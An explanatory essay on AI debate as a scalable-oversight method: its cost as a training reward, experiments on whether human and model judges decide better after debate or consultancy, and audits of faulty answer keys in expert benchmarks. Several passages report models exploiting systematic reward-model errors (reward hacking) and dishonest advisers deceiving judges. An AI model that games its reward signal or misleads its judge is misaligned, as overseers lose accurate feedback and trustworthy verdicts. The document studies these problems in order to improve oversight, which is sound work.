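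Better verdicts can make training cheaper. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a research agent for about $1,700, roughly half what Marro and colleagues paid in model fees for one evaluation. An earlier agent, DR Tulu, cost over $30,000 to train. The newer agent reached the same average score in 140 training steps instead of 1,900. Its developers credit more detailed grading criteria, built from the evidence each answer should contain, though other differences between the projects may have contributed. If more informative rewards can shorten training that much, a developer shouldn't reject debate just because each verdict costs several times more.

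Developers can also avoid debating every answer by training a reward model on a smaller set of debates. DeepSeek had an earlier model compare pairs of replies, four times per pair, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear verdict. It used them to train a reward model that scored replies during reinforcement learning. Replacing the comparisons with one $1.34 debate for each pair kept would cost about $88,000, compared with $7.1 million for debating every answer.

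People would still have to check the AI judge. If experts graded 385 answers every 400 steps of a training run as long as R1-Zero's, they would grade about 10,000 answers over 26 checks, at a cost of $250,000. Having experts grade a single evaluation to within one percentage point would cost almost exactly the same. So when AI judges give the verdicts and people only calibrate them, training and precise evaluation need about the same amount of expert time.

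Evaluation's remaining advantage is that an evaluator can correct an average. If the evaluator knows that the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers, they can correct a model's score, because the correction depends only on the total number of mistakes. A developer training a model with the same judge can know that rate and still not know which answers were wrongly rewarded. Random mistakes would mostly slow training down, but the model can learn to exploit systematic ones.

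DeepSeek used no learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. It reasoned that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training and that retraining the reward models takes a lot of computation. In the final stage of training R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. The reward model could have scored many more replies with little extra computation, but its scores would have become less trustworthy as training continued.

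## Whether judges decide better after hearing a debate

The number of verdicts and expert labels an evaluation needs depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, so a debate is worth running only if it makes the judge more accurate. Early experiments tested this by having judges answer questions about a short story they had barely read or not read at all, which is quite unlike checking an expert's answer. Later experiments used tasks closer to an evaluator's, and their results are more mixed.

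### When the judge can't read the text

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a story wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help judges who had only a short time to scan the story. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals commissioned from professional writers. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. Those differences could be due to chance, but judges who read arguments were also more often confidently wrong.

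The choice of baseline explains part of this result. Judges who saw no arguments still saw the extracts that the writers had picked from the story, and Parrish and colleagues already knew that such extracts help. The experiment therefore tested whether arguments help judges who already have the extracts, and it found no benefit.

Michael and colleagues let judges read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. With human debaters and advisers, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. Without an opponent to contradict them, advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

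The difference disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing, with judges 78% accurate after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 kept repeating the same quotations, and it was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer.

Michael and colleagues told judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. The debaters, who had read the stories, thought that about 3% of those answers were probably or definitely wrong and another 10% were arguable. A judge could therefore score a point by guessing the mistaken answer a writer had in mind, whereas someone repairing an answer key needs the judge to say that the writer was wrong.

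A few months later, Khan and colleagues got debate to work with AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. The human results come from 953 judgments by 21 trained judges.

| Judge | Unaided | Assigned consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
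| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

Showing judges more persuasive arguments made them more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This is some of the best early evidence that debate can work better as models improve. Khan and colleagues also found that discarding every human verdict given with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy on them to 94%. Letting the judge ask the debaters questions made no difference.

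All of this relied on software that marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Many disputes over answer keys depend on reasoning that no quotation can settle.

### When the judge sees everything

An evaluator who has the text can simply give it to the judge. Kenton and colleagues included that option when they tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. On the three tasks with a hidden article, every judge, even the weakest, did best when it could read the article. Debate came second for most judges. It beat both assigned consultancy and no assistance, except that the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than alone.

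On the other tasks, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Debate still beat assigned consultancy on every task. Compared with the unaided judge, the results on the text-only tasks depended on the model:

| Judge of debates between copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 | Effect of debate compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
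| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues regard the middle two rows as the fairest test, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Of those two results, one is a small gain and the other could be chance. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or made their judgments worse, perhaps because they then gave more weight to their own reasoning than to the debaters' better reasoning.

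These models are now far out of date, and results with newer ones are different. In the programming and puzzle experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges that could see the whole problem gained at least 14 points in three of five model pairs, and almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message. So model judges can now benefit even when no text is hidden from them. In the DeepMind training runs, an extra rebuttal helped only after Brown-Cohen and Kenton had weakened the judge.

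But newer judges also know more, so a debate has less to add. Five commercial models picked the true statement from Carro and colleagues' pairs about little-known developments 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything else. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance. A debate may also hurt the accuracy of a judge that can't follow the arguments. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, about what it would have scored by guessing.

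### Why assigned consultancy is easy to beat

Debate beats assigned consultancy more consistently than it beats any other alternative. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that this result shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is the wrong one half the time. The result is weak evidence that debate beats the methods an evaluator would otherwise use.

The effect of the coin flip is easy to calculate. Suppose a judge is right with probability *c* when the adviser is right and *w* when the adviser is wrong. If the adviser is right with probability *p*, then

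judge's accuracy = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

In assigned consultancy, the adviser argues for the right answer half the time. In the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, judges were correct 60% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, and 74% of the time overall. If right and wrong advisers were equally common, judges were correct about 88% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer. At those rates, consultancy would match debate's 84% accuracy if advisers argued for the right answer about 86% of the time. If advisers chose their own answers and were right more often than that, judges would be more accurate with consultancy than with debate.

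This assumes that judges would respond to both kinds of adviser in the same way, but there is some evidence for the general pattern. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at sessions in which the adviser defended the answer it would have picked anyway (open consultancy). On tasks with an article hidden from the judge, the adviser picked correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other tasks, where advisers were right less often, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

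The weakness of open consultancy is that the judge tends to go along with the adviser. When the adviser was wrong, judges noticed far more often in open debate than in open consultancy. Someone who wants the highest average accuracy may therefore prefer a good adviser, while someone looking for a strong model's mistakes has more reason to add an opponent.

Conversation with the adviser may be part of what makes consultancy a poor baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Honest advisers had a smaller advantage over dishonest ones when the judge could question the adviser than when it read a single argument, or even when it ignored the adviser completely. This was a small demonstration with one weak judge.

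When debate is used for measurement, the right comparison depends on whom it would replace. If a contractor or a model already checks the answers, that same judge should be tested with a debate and with only the question and candidate answers. The judge should have the same documents in both cases, since otherwise the debate gets credit for information that the evaluator could have provided directly. If the alternative is an expert, the debate has to come close to the expert's accuracy for less money. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment scored 88%, compared with 89% for people who had the story. But the "experts" in that experiment only had to read a short story, while expertise in a field like organic chemistry takes much longer to acquire.

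### Judges who already have an opinion

People in the story experiments had no reason to favour either answer, but someone checking a scientific claim often does. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half broadly accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. Each judge answered before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which had sources to cite and either debated a copy of itself or acted as an assigned consultant.

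| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise debate's 15.2-point lead over consultancy among judges who accepted the consensus. But debate improved those judges' accuracy by only 6.9 points, and most of the rest of the lead comes from consultancy making its judges less accurate. An evaluator should focus on the 6.9-point gain, because it compares judges' accuracy after a debate with their own unaided accuracy.

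Across both groups, judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% with an incorrect one. By the formula above, consultancy with an honest adviser would match debate's 70.1% if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. Models have improved since GPT-4o, so current ones should easily reach that accuracy on claims like these.

Among judges who accepted the consensus, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Judges' stated confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after a debate, which is useful if an evaluator plans to act on the confident verdicts and recheck the others.

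Carro and colleagues published a similar test with much stronger debaters in October 2026. Each person chose between two statements unaided, then read one debate and chose again. About half began with a false general belief that fitted the wrong statement, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main comparison, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

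The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks because this group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the three groups was about ten points. That is a useful improvement over an unaided lay person, but judges who are right 54% to 63% of the time cannot replace an expert.

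Combining several people's verdicts improved accuracy more than having them talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion added almost nothing, and among panels of identical AI judges it tended to pull members towards the majority view. On these panels, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs.

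### Judges who know what the model thinks

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. A judge who knows that a model is usually right may start out believing its answer and interpret everything else to fit it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with questions on medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on three-quarters of the questions, and participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

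In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to a model about them and answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, much as in double consultancy. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no reliable benefit from the arguments. Either group would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer.

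But when the model's original answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, but Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with AI judges. If the pattern holds up, showing both sides is more useful for auditing than the overall scores suggest, because auditors are looking for plausible answers that are wrong.

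The second study gave people far more opportunity to find the model's mistakes. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. All of them saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and half also got a list of GPT-4's suggested questions that they could research to check the answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts later judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to be useful.

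Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. They may have taken each claim they confirmed as support for the whole answer. A mostly accurate explanation can still reach the wrong conclusion, as the argument for eight NMR signals does.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of the ten beat all 106 participants in the main study, and two did worse than nearly all of those participants. Ten people are too few to say much about the average, but the two highest scores raise the possibility that seeing the model's answer holds back the best checkers.

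Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants overall may have succeeded mainly by using their own answer when they knew it and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy no longer helps once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

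The same bias could affect people who check answer keys, because they tend to assume that a benchmark written by specialists has the right answers. A simple precaution is to show the judge both candidate answers without saying which one is in the key. The judge may still guess which one it is, but has to consider the case for each.

In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no protocol that had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the adviser was a modern frontier model. Debate beat open consultancy in Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs, but those judges were AI models.

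### Disputes over expert-level questions

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like an evaluator's task. Its expert-level questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate subjects) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. The disagreements were real, because two strong models first answered independently and the researchers then kept 620 cases in which exactly one was right.

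They compared debate with a cooperative procedure called disagreement resolution:

1. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the particular premise or step on which they disagree.
2. Each model reconsiders, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
3. The models repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
4. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

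In the NMR example, the models might turn out to agree about the puckered ring and disagree only about whether it flips quickly at room temperature. The model that missed the flip can then change its answer, which the rules of an assigned debate forbid.

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of questions, advisers and judges. The table averages the results for the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The "better adviser" is whichever of the two advisers was right more often when it answered alone.

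| Advisers and questions | Unaided judge | Better adviser alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, GPQA | 25% | 60% | 57% | 57% | 67% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, SuperGPQA | 16% | 69% | 64% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Humanity's Last Exam | 16% | 64% | 57% | 40% | 38% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, GPQA | 23% | 65% | 56% | 58% | 76% |
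| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, SuperGPQA | 18% | 68% | 55% | 44% | 66% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, Humanity's Last Exam | 19% | 61% | 53% | 37% | 61% |
| Average | 20% | 65% | 57% | 49% | 62% |

One of the two advisers was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin between their answers would have scored 50%. Judges averaged 49.2% with debate, more than double the unaided judge's accuracy, but they gained nothing from the debates beyond a shortlist of two answers. They did better with double consultancy. In contrast, the judge of Arnesen and colleagues' trained debaters did slightly better with debate than with double consultancy even on hard questions, by 65.7% to 62.0%.

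Disagreement resolution did better mainly because it left the judge with little to decide. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer in all but two of 607 cases. The accuracy figures therefore mostly measure how often two strong models reach the right answer through discussion. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 on GPQA, they did so often enough to beat the better adviser by about ten points. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually agreed on a wrong answer, and the judge accepted it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally trying to follow their instructions and reason reliably, which some safety evaluators can't assume.

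On average, an evaluator would have done slightly better by skipping the exchange and trusting the better adviser, which was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% for disagreement resolution. The evaluator would need to know which adviser was better, but a small labelled sample could often show this. Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also depended on having a weak judge. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three by unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate for the weakest judge and about three points behind for the others. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B are both very weak by the standards of late 2026, so debate's poor results here may be due more to those judges than to debate itself.

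The scores also depend on the benchmarks' answer keys being correct. When a key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will disagree with one that makes the same mistake as the question's writer, so questions on which two strong models disagree are likely to include some with faulty keys. Some verdicts counted as wrong may therefore have been right, and an expert would have to review the questions to determine how many.

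## Settling disputed answer keys in expert-written benchmarks

Several groups have reviewed well-known expert-written benchmarks and found faults in one-sixth to more than two-fifths of the questions. They used models to flag suspicious questions, experts to judge them, or both, but none relied on a formal debate to decide whether an answer key was right. Their results show how much repair the keys need and what kinds of dispute a debate would have to settle.

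### How many entries are faulty

GPQA reports that, during the benchmark's construction, experts answering questions written by others in their field matched the writer's answer 65% of the time. A mismatch doesn't prove that a question is faulty, because an expert can get a good question wrong. David Rein, who led the project, read the experts' comments with colleagues and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the expert had described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

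Both figures cover every question the project collected. Most published scores use GPQA Diamond, a smaller set that includes a question only if both experts chose the writer's answer, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Rein still expects some errors in this set, since an expert can choose the writer's answer for the wrong reason, but guesses that this is uncommon.

Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from many academic fields, has faced more outside scrutiny. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with the help of experts. In 2025 it reported that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them (± 3.7 percentage points). Scale AI, which helped create the exam, then reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated expert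 disagreement at about 18%. That figure rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between the two estimates may come from the number of objections needed to call a question faulty.

The exam's physics questions have similar problems. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 of them in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically impossible.

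How the exam was built helps explain these rates. Writers had to show that leading models failed each question, and reviewers didn't have to verify the full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. A question with a wrong key passes the first test almost automatically. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the rest. Out of 1,000 submissions, the filter removes 760 of the 950 questions with correct keys but keeps nearly all of the 50 with wrong ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. If models can answer 90% of the questions with correct keys, it rises to about 34%. Benchmarks that include only questions the best models get wrong will tend to have worse keys as models improve, unless reviewers also become more careful.

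### How the auditors reached their decisions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those the exam ranks. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written explanation separately.
2. Several leading models each attempted the question eight times, and a model compared their answers with the key.
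3. Alibaba's own reviewers considered both kinds of evidence. They accepted a question unchanged only if they had positive reason to think that the question and the answer were sound.
4. If a question looked repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction, and models supplied further candidates.
5. Expert reviewers chose or combined the proposals, or left the question unresolved.

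The models' answers counted only as evidence. If several strong models all failed a question, the experts could recheck it, but agreement between the models and the key didn't prove the key right.

The reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which isn't scored, and many of the unresolved questions were in engineering, the humanities and physics, where the reviewers often couldn't establish whether an answer was right. So the repaired and unresolved questions, nearly three-quarters of the total, can't all be counted as having wrong keys.

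The models' scores allow a better estimate of how many faults affected scoring. The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions. "Edited" questions are those whose wording or answer the reviewers changed.

| Model | All questions, before and after repair | Edited questions, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
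| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

Dividing a model's gain on the whole exam by its gain on the edited questions gives the share of questions that were edited, assuming its scores on the unedited questions stayed the same. This gives 26% for five of the seven models. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or the answer that the reviewers could repair, which is close to FutureHouse's estimate for chemistry and biology.

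The repairs raised every model's score by roughly eight to twelve points but did not change the overall ranking, except to break a tie. On the edited questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. On the whole exam, it still trailed Gemini 3 Pro, but the gap shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

The weaker models did surprisingly well on the repaired questions. Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% of them right but, by the same arithmetic, only about 24% of the rest. The entry filter may be part of the reason, since an easy question could get into the exam only if its key was wrong. The rest also includes the unresolved questions, some of which probably still have faulty keys. Reviewers who saw the models' candidate answers may also have been swayed by them. Experts could test for this by repairing a sample of questions without seeing any model's answer.

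Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted every problem in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, but it needed even more correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but waited for a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The corrected version came out a month later. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all.

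Epoch AI, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), called the errors "small but critical" and reported that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed similar. Two separate audits therefore changed how capable the models looked far more than which one looked best.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the FrontierMath audit, because Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of the problems private to stop models from training on them. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to much of it. Because most people can't see the answers to challenge them, correcting the key depends heavily on the maintainer's willingness to look for mistakes.

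Sometimes the person who wrote the answer key corrects it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each with the contributor's own solution. The initial grading marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved correctly. Consultation with the contributors showed that the errors were in the original solutions, and after the contributors corrected them, Astra's answers matched on all of these problems. Its final score was 49 out of 50. These corrections are unusually convincing because the contributors had reason to defend their original answers.

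### Adjudicating a dispute by debate

All of these audits end with an expert weighing two or more answers, and a debate could organise that step. Yeadon and colleagues came close to this when they had two models argue over which solutions to the physics questions contained errors. The outcome matched the physicists' labels on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions that both had covered, but the lead author still settled the final labels.

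A debate over an answer key could run as follows:

1. A strong model, or a user who doubts the key, supplies a rival answer.
2. The maintainer labels the two answers A and B at random and doesn't tell the judge which is in the key.
3. One debater defends the key's answer and the other defends the rival. Each has to identify a specific error in the opposing answer and attach a witness if possible.
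4. Each debater replies once. Either may concede, or argue that the question has no single right answer.
5. The judge rules, and the maintainer then looks up which answer was in the key.

The judge needs four possible verdicts, not just A or B, because many of the disputes the auditors found were about the question itself.

| Verdict | When it applies | What the maintainer does | Example from a benchmark |
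|---|---|---|---|
| Key right | The challenge fails or the challenger concedes | Keeps the entry | A GPQA expert disagreed with the writer, then described their own slip |
| Key wrong | The key's answer contains an error and the rival answer withstands criticism | Replaces the answer and rescores every model | Contributors to TheoPhysEval corrected their own solutions |
| Question ill-posed | Reasonable readings lead to different answers, or the question contradicts itself | Rewrites the question, accepts several answers or removes it | A physics question omitted a value that the answer depends on |
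| Unresolved | Neither side's evidence settles the matter | Leaves the entry out of the main score and asks a specialist | The 689 questions that Alibaba's reviewers set aside |

If the debate shows that the key is wrong but the rival answer fails too, the entry stays unresolved until someone finds an answer that holds up.

The physics question in the third row, from Humanity's Last Exam, used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a piece of metal to the number of loading cycles it can survive. The question didn't give the maximum number of cycles needed to solve it. The key assumed ten million, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that one million is an equally standard choice. A judge who had to pick one answer would penalise competent solvers who chose the other. Chandra and colleagues found two questions in their own benchmark that relied on unstated conventions, and changed the key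 to accept every convention the models had used.

The default verdict should be "unresolved" when the evidence is thin. Zhai and colleagues reason that leaving out a sound question only makes a benchmark smaller, while keeping a faulty one distorts the comparison between models. The same reasoning applies to a question whose corrected answer is doubtful.

Hiding the key from the judge is worth the small effort it takes. Yeadon and colleagues asked seven models to look for errors in written solutions, and gave them a reference answer described as known to be correct. When a solution had reached a wrong answer and the researchers supplied that same wrong answer as the reference, the models reported an error 66 percentage points less often than with the true reference, and 39 points less often than with no reference. Stronger models were misled too. Claude Fable 5 reported errors in 83% of these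 solutions without a reference, but in only 19% with the false one.

The models also invented faults in sound solutions. A false reference increased the share of these solutions in which they reported an error by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the new cases they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. A judge who knows which answer is in the key may therefore both favour it and raise a detailed but false objection to a correct rival answer.

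### A dispute over speculative decoding

One of the errors that Zhai and colleagues corrected shows how such a debate might go. The question, from Humanity's Last Exam, concerned speculative decoding, a technique for making a language model write faster. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the larger target model checks them together. The target accepts a proposed token *t* with probability

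min(1, *P*_target(*t*) / *P*_draft(*t*)),

where each *P* is the probability that the model gives to that token. The question asked what acceptance rate to expect, as a sanity check, if the same model plays both parts. The key's answer was "less than 1". Suppose a challenger proposes "exactly 1".

The key's defender would start with the hardware. A draft model produces one token at a time, so the chip multiplies a matrix by a vector. The target model checks several tokens at once, so the chip multiplies a matrix by another matrix. These routines can add up the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so two copies of one model may give slightly different probabilities. If the draft copy gives a token a probability of 0.5000 and the target copy gives it 0.4999, the target accepts it with probability 0.9998. Averaged over all the tokens the draft might propose, the acceptance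 rate is

1 − ½ Σ |*P*_draft(*t*) − *P*_target(*t*)|,

so any difference at all puts it below 1.

The challenger would answer that the same model gives the same probabilities by definition, so the ratio is always 1 and the target accepts every token. Rounding depends on the chip and the software, which aren't part of the algorithm. The check is also useful to engineers, because a rate much lower than the theoretical value of 1 suggests a bug.

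The defender could reply that an engineer who ran the check might well see 0.9998. But the debaters now agree about the formula and rounding, and disagree only about whether the question concerns the algorithm or a particular machine running it. A judge who knows nothing about graphics chips can look for the answer to that in the question's wording.

Zhai and colleagues ruled that the key was wrong and replaced it with "exactly 1", arguing that the original answer confused a quirk of implementation with a property of the algorithm. That is the more natural reading if the question doesn't mention hardware. A judge could also reasonably call the question ill-posed, since its writer evidently had a running system in mind. The repaired entry would be nearly the same either way, because the maintainer would add "ignoring rounding error" and make the answer 1. The verdict does affect old scores.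 If the key was wrong, models that answered "less than 1" lose a point, but if the question was ill-posed, the fair course is to drop it from scores obtained with the old wording.

Many disputes need less argument than this one. For a mathematics question from the same exam, the answer key gave a general formula in *n*, and working out a few small cases showed that the formula was wrong. A single critique that included those cases would settle the dispute. A full debate is more useful when, as here, both answers rest on true statements and the judge has to work out which statement the question is about.

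### When a flawed benchmark is still useful

David Rein argues that a benchmark with many faulty questions can still be useful without repairs. If experts agree with the key on 74% of the questions, evaluators can treat 74% as a ceiling. Scores below it still measure how well models answer hard science questions, assuming that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the key on the faulty ones. Evaluators should not interpret differences above the ceiling this way, because those gains increasingly come from predicting the question writers' mistakes.

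A simple formula shows what this depends on. Let *s* be the share of sound questions, *a* the model's accuracy on them, and *m* how often it matches the key on the faulty ones. Then

score = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*m*.

If *m* is zero, the highest possible score is *s*, and a model with a higher *a* always gets a higher score. Evaluators then need to know only *s*, which they can estimate from a sample instead of repairing every entry. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath support Rein on this point, because large corrections hardly changed the rankings.

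The argument is weaker when *m* differs between models. Suppose 74% of the questions are sound. One model answers 80% of those correctly and never matches a faulty key, so it scores 59.2%. Another answers 70% of the sound questions correctly but matches 30% of the faulty keys, perhaps because it saw the benchmark during training, so it scores 59.6%. The worse model scores higher, although both are well below the ceiling. When scores are this close, evaluators need to repair the key before they can trust the ranking.

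A model can also score above the ceiling without any skill at predicting mistakes. In early 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks graded by automated tests instead of an answer key. OpenAI later audited it and judged about 30% of its tasks broken, even though the best models passed 80.3% of the public ones. If the public tasks are typical, a model that passed every sound task would still have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high. NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that the faults OpenAI found include tests so weak that an incomplete solution can pass. Faults like that raise scores, so the share of sound tasks isn't a ceiling.

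Errors in an answer key are most serious when people need to know how capable a model is, rather than which model is better. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 of the original benchmark. Only about 57% of the problems in those tiers needed no correction or removal, so if the model got no credit on the rest, it had already solved about 87% of the sound ones. After the repairs, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3. If a developer had promised extra safeguards once a model reached 70%, the errors could have kept any model from reaching that score. Evaluators can adjust for the errors if they know how many problems are affected, but Epoch AI announced their full extent only after GPT-5.4 Pro's score was public.

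### Auditing only the questions that strong models miss

Experts' time is expensive, so auditors often look first at the questions on which a strong model disagrees with the key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people had already screened for fairness. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found signs that models had seen some of the problems in training, and stopped using the benchmark.

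OpenAI's audit covered 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified and found 59.4% of those tasks faulty, which supports a minimum of about 16% for the whole benchmark (0.276 × 0.594). The 59.4% rate does not extend to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were especially likely to have this fault. The other tasks may have different faults. For example, tests that accept wrong solutions are more likely to turn up among the tasks that models pass.

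The choice of questions also biases the corrected scores. Suppose a multiple-choice benchmark has 1,000 questions, 100 of which have wrong keys, and a model answers as follows:

| Questions | Right answer | Matches the wrong key | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with right keys | 810 | – | 90 |
| 100 with wrong keys | 60 | 20 | 20 |

The model's original score is 83%, because it gets credit for 810 right answers and for 20 wrong answers that match a wrong key. Auditors who check all 170 of its apparent mistakes find 80 wrong keys and give the model 60 more points, for a corrected score of 89%. This is two percentage points above its true accuracy of 87%, because the auditors never checked the questions behind those 20 wrong answers. A rival model that answered those questions correctly is still marked wrong on them. The audit therefore favours the model whose disagreements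 with the key were used to choose which questions to check.

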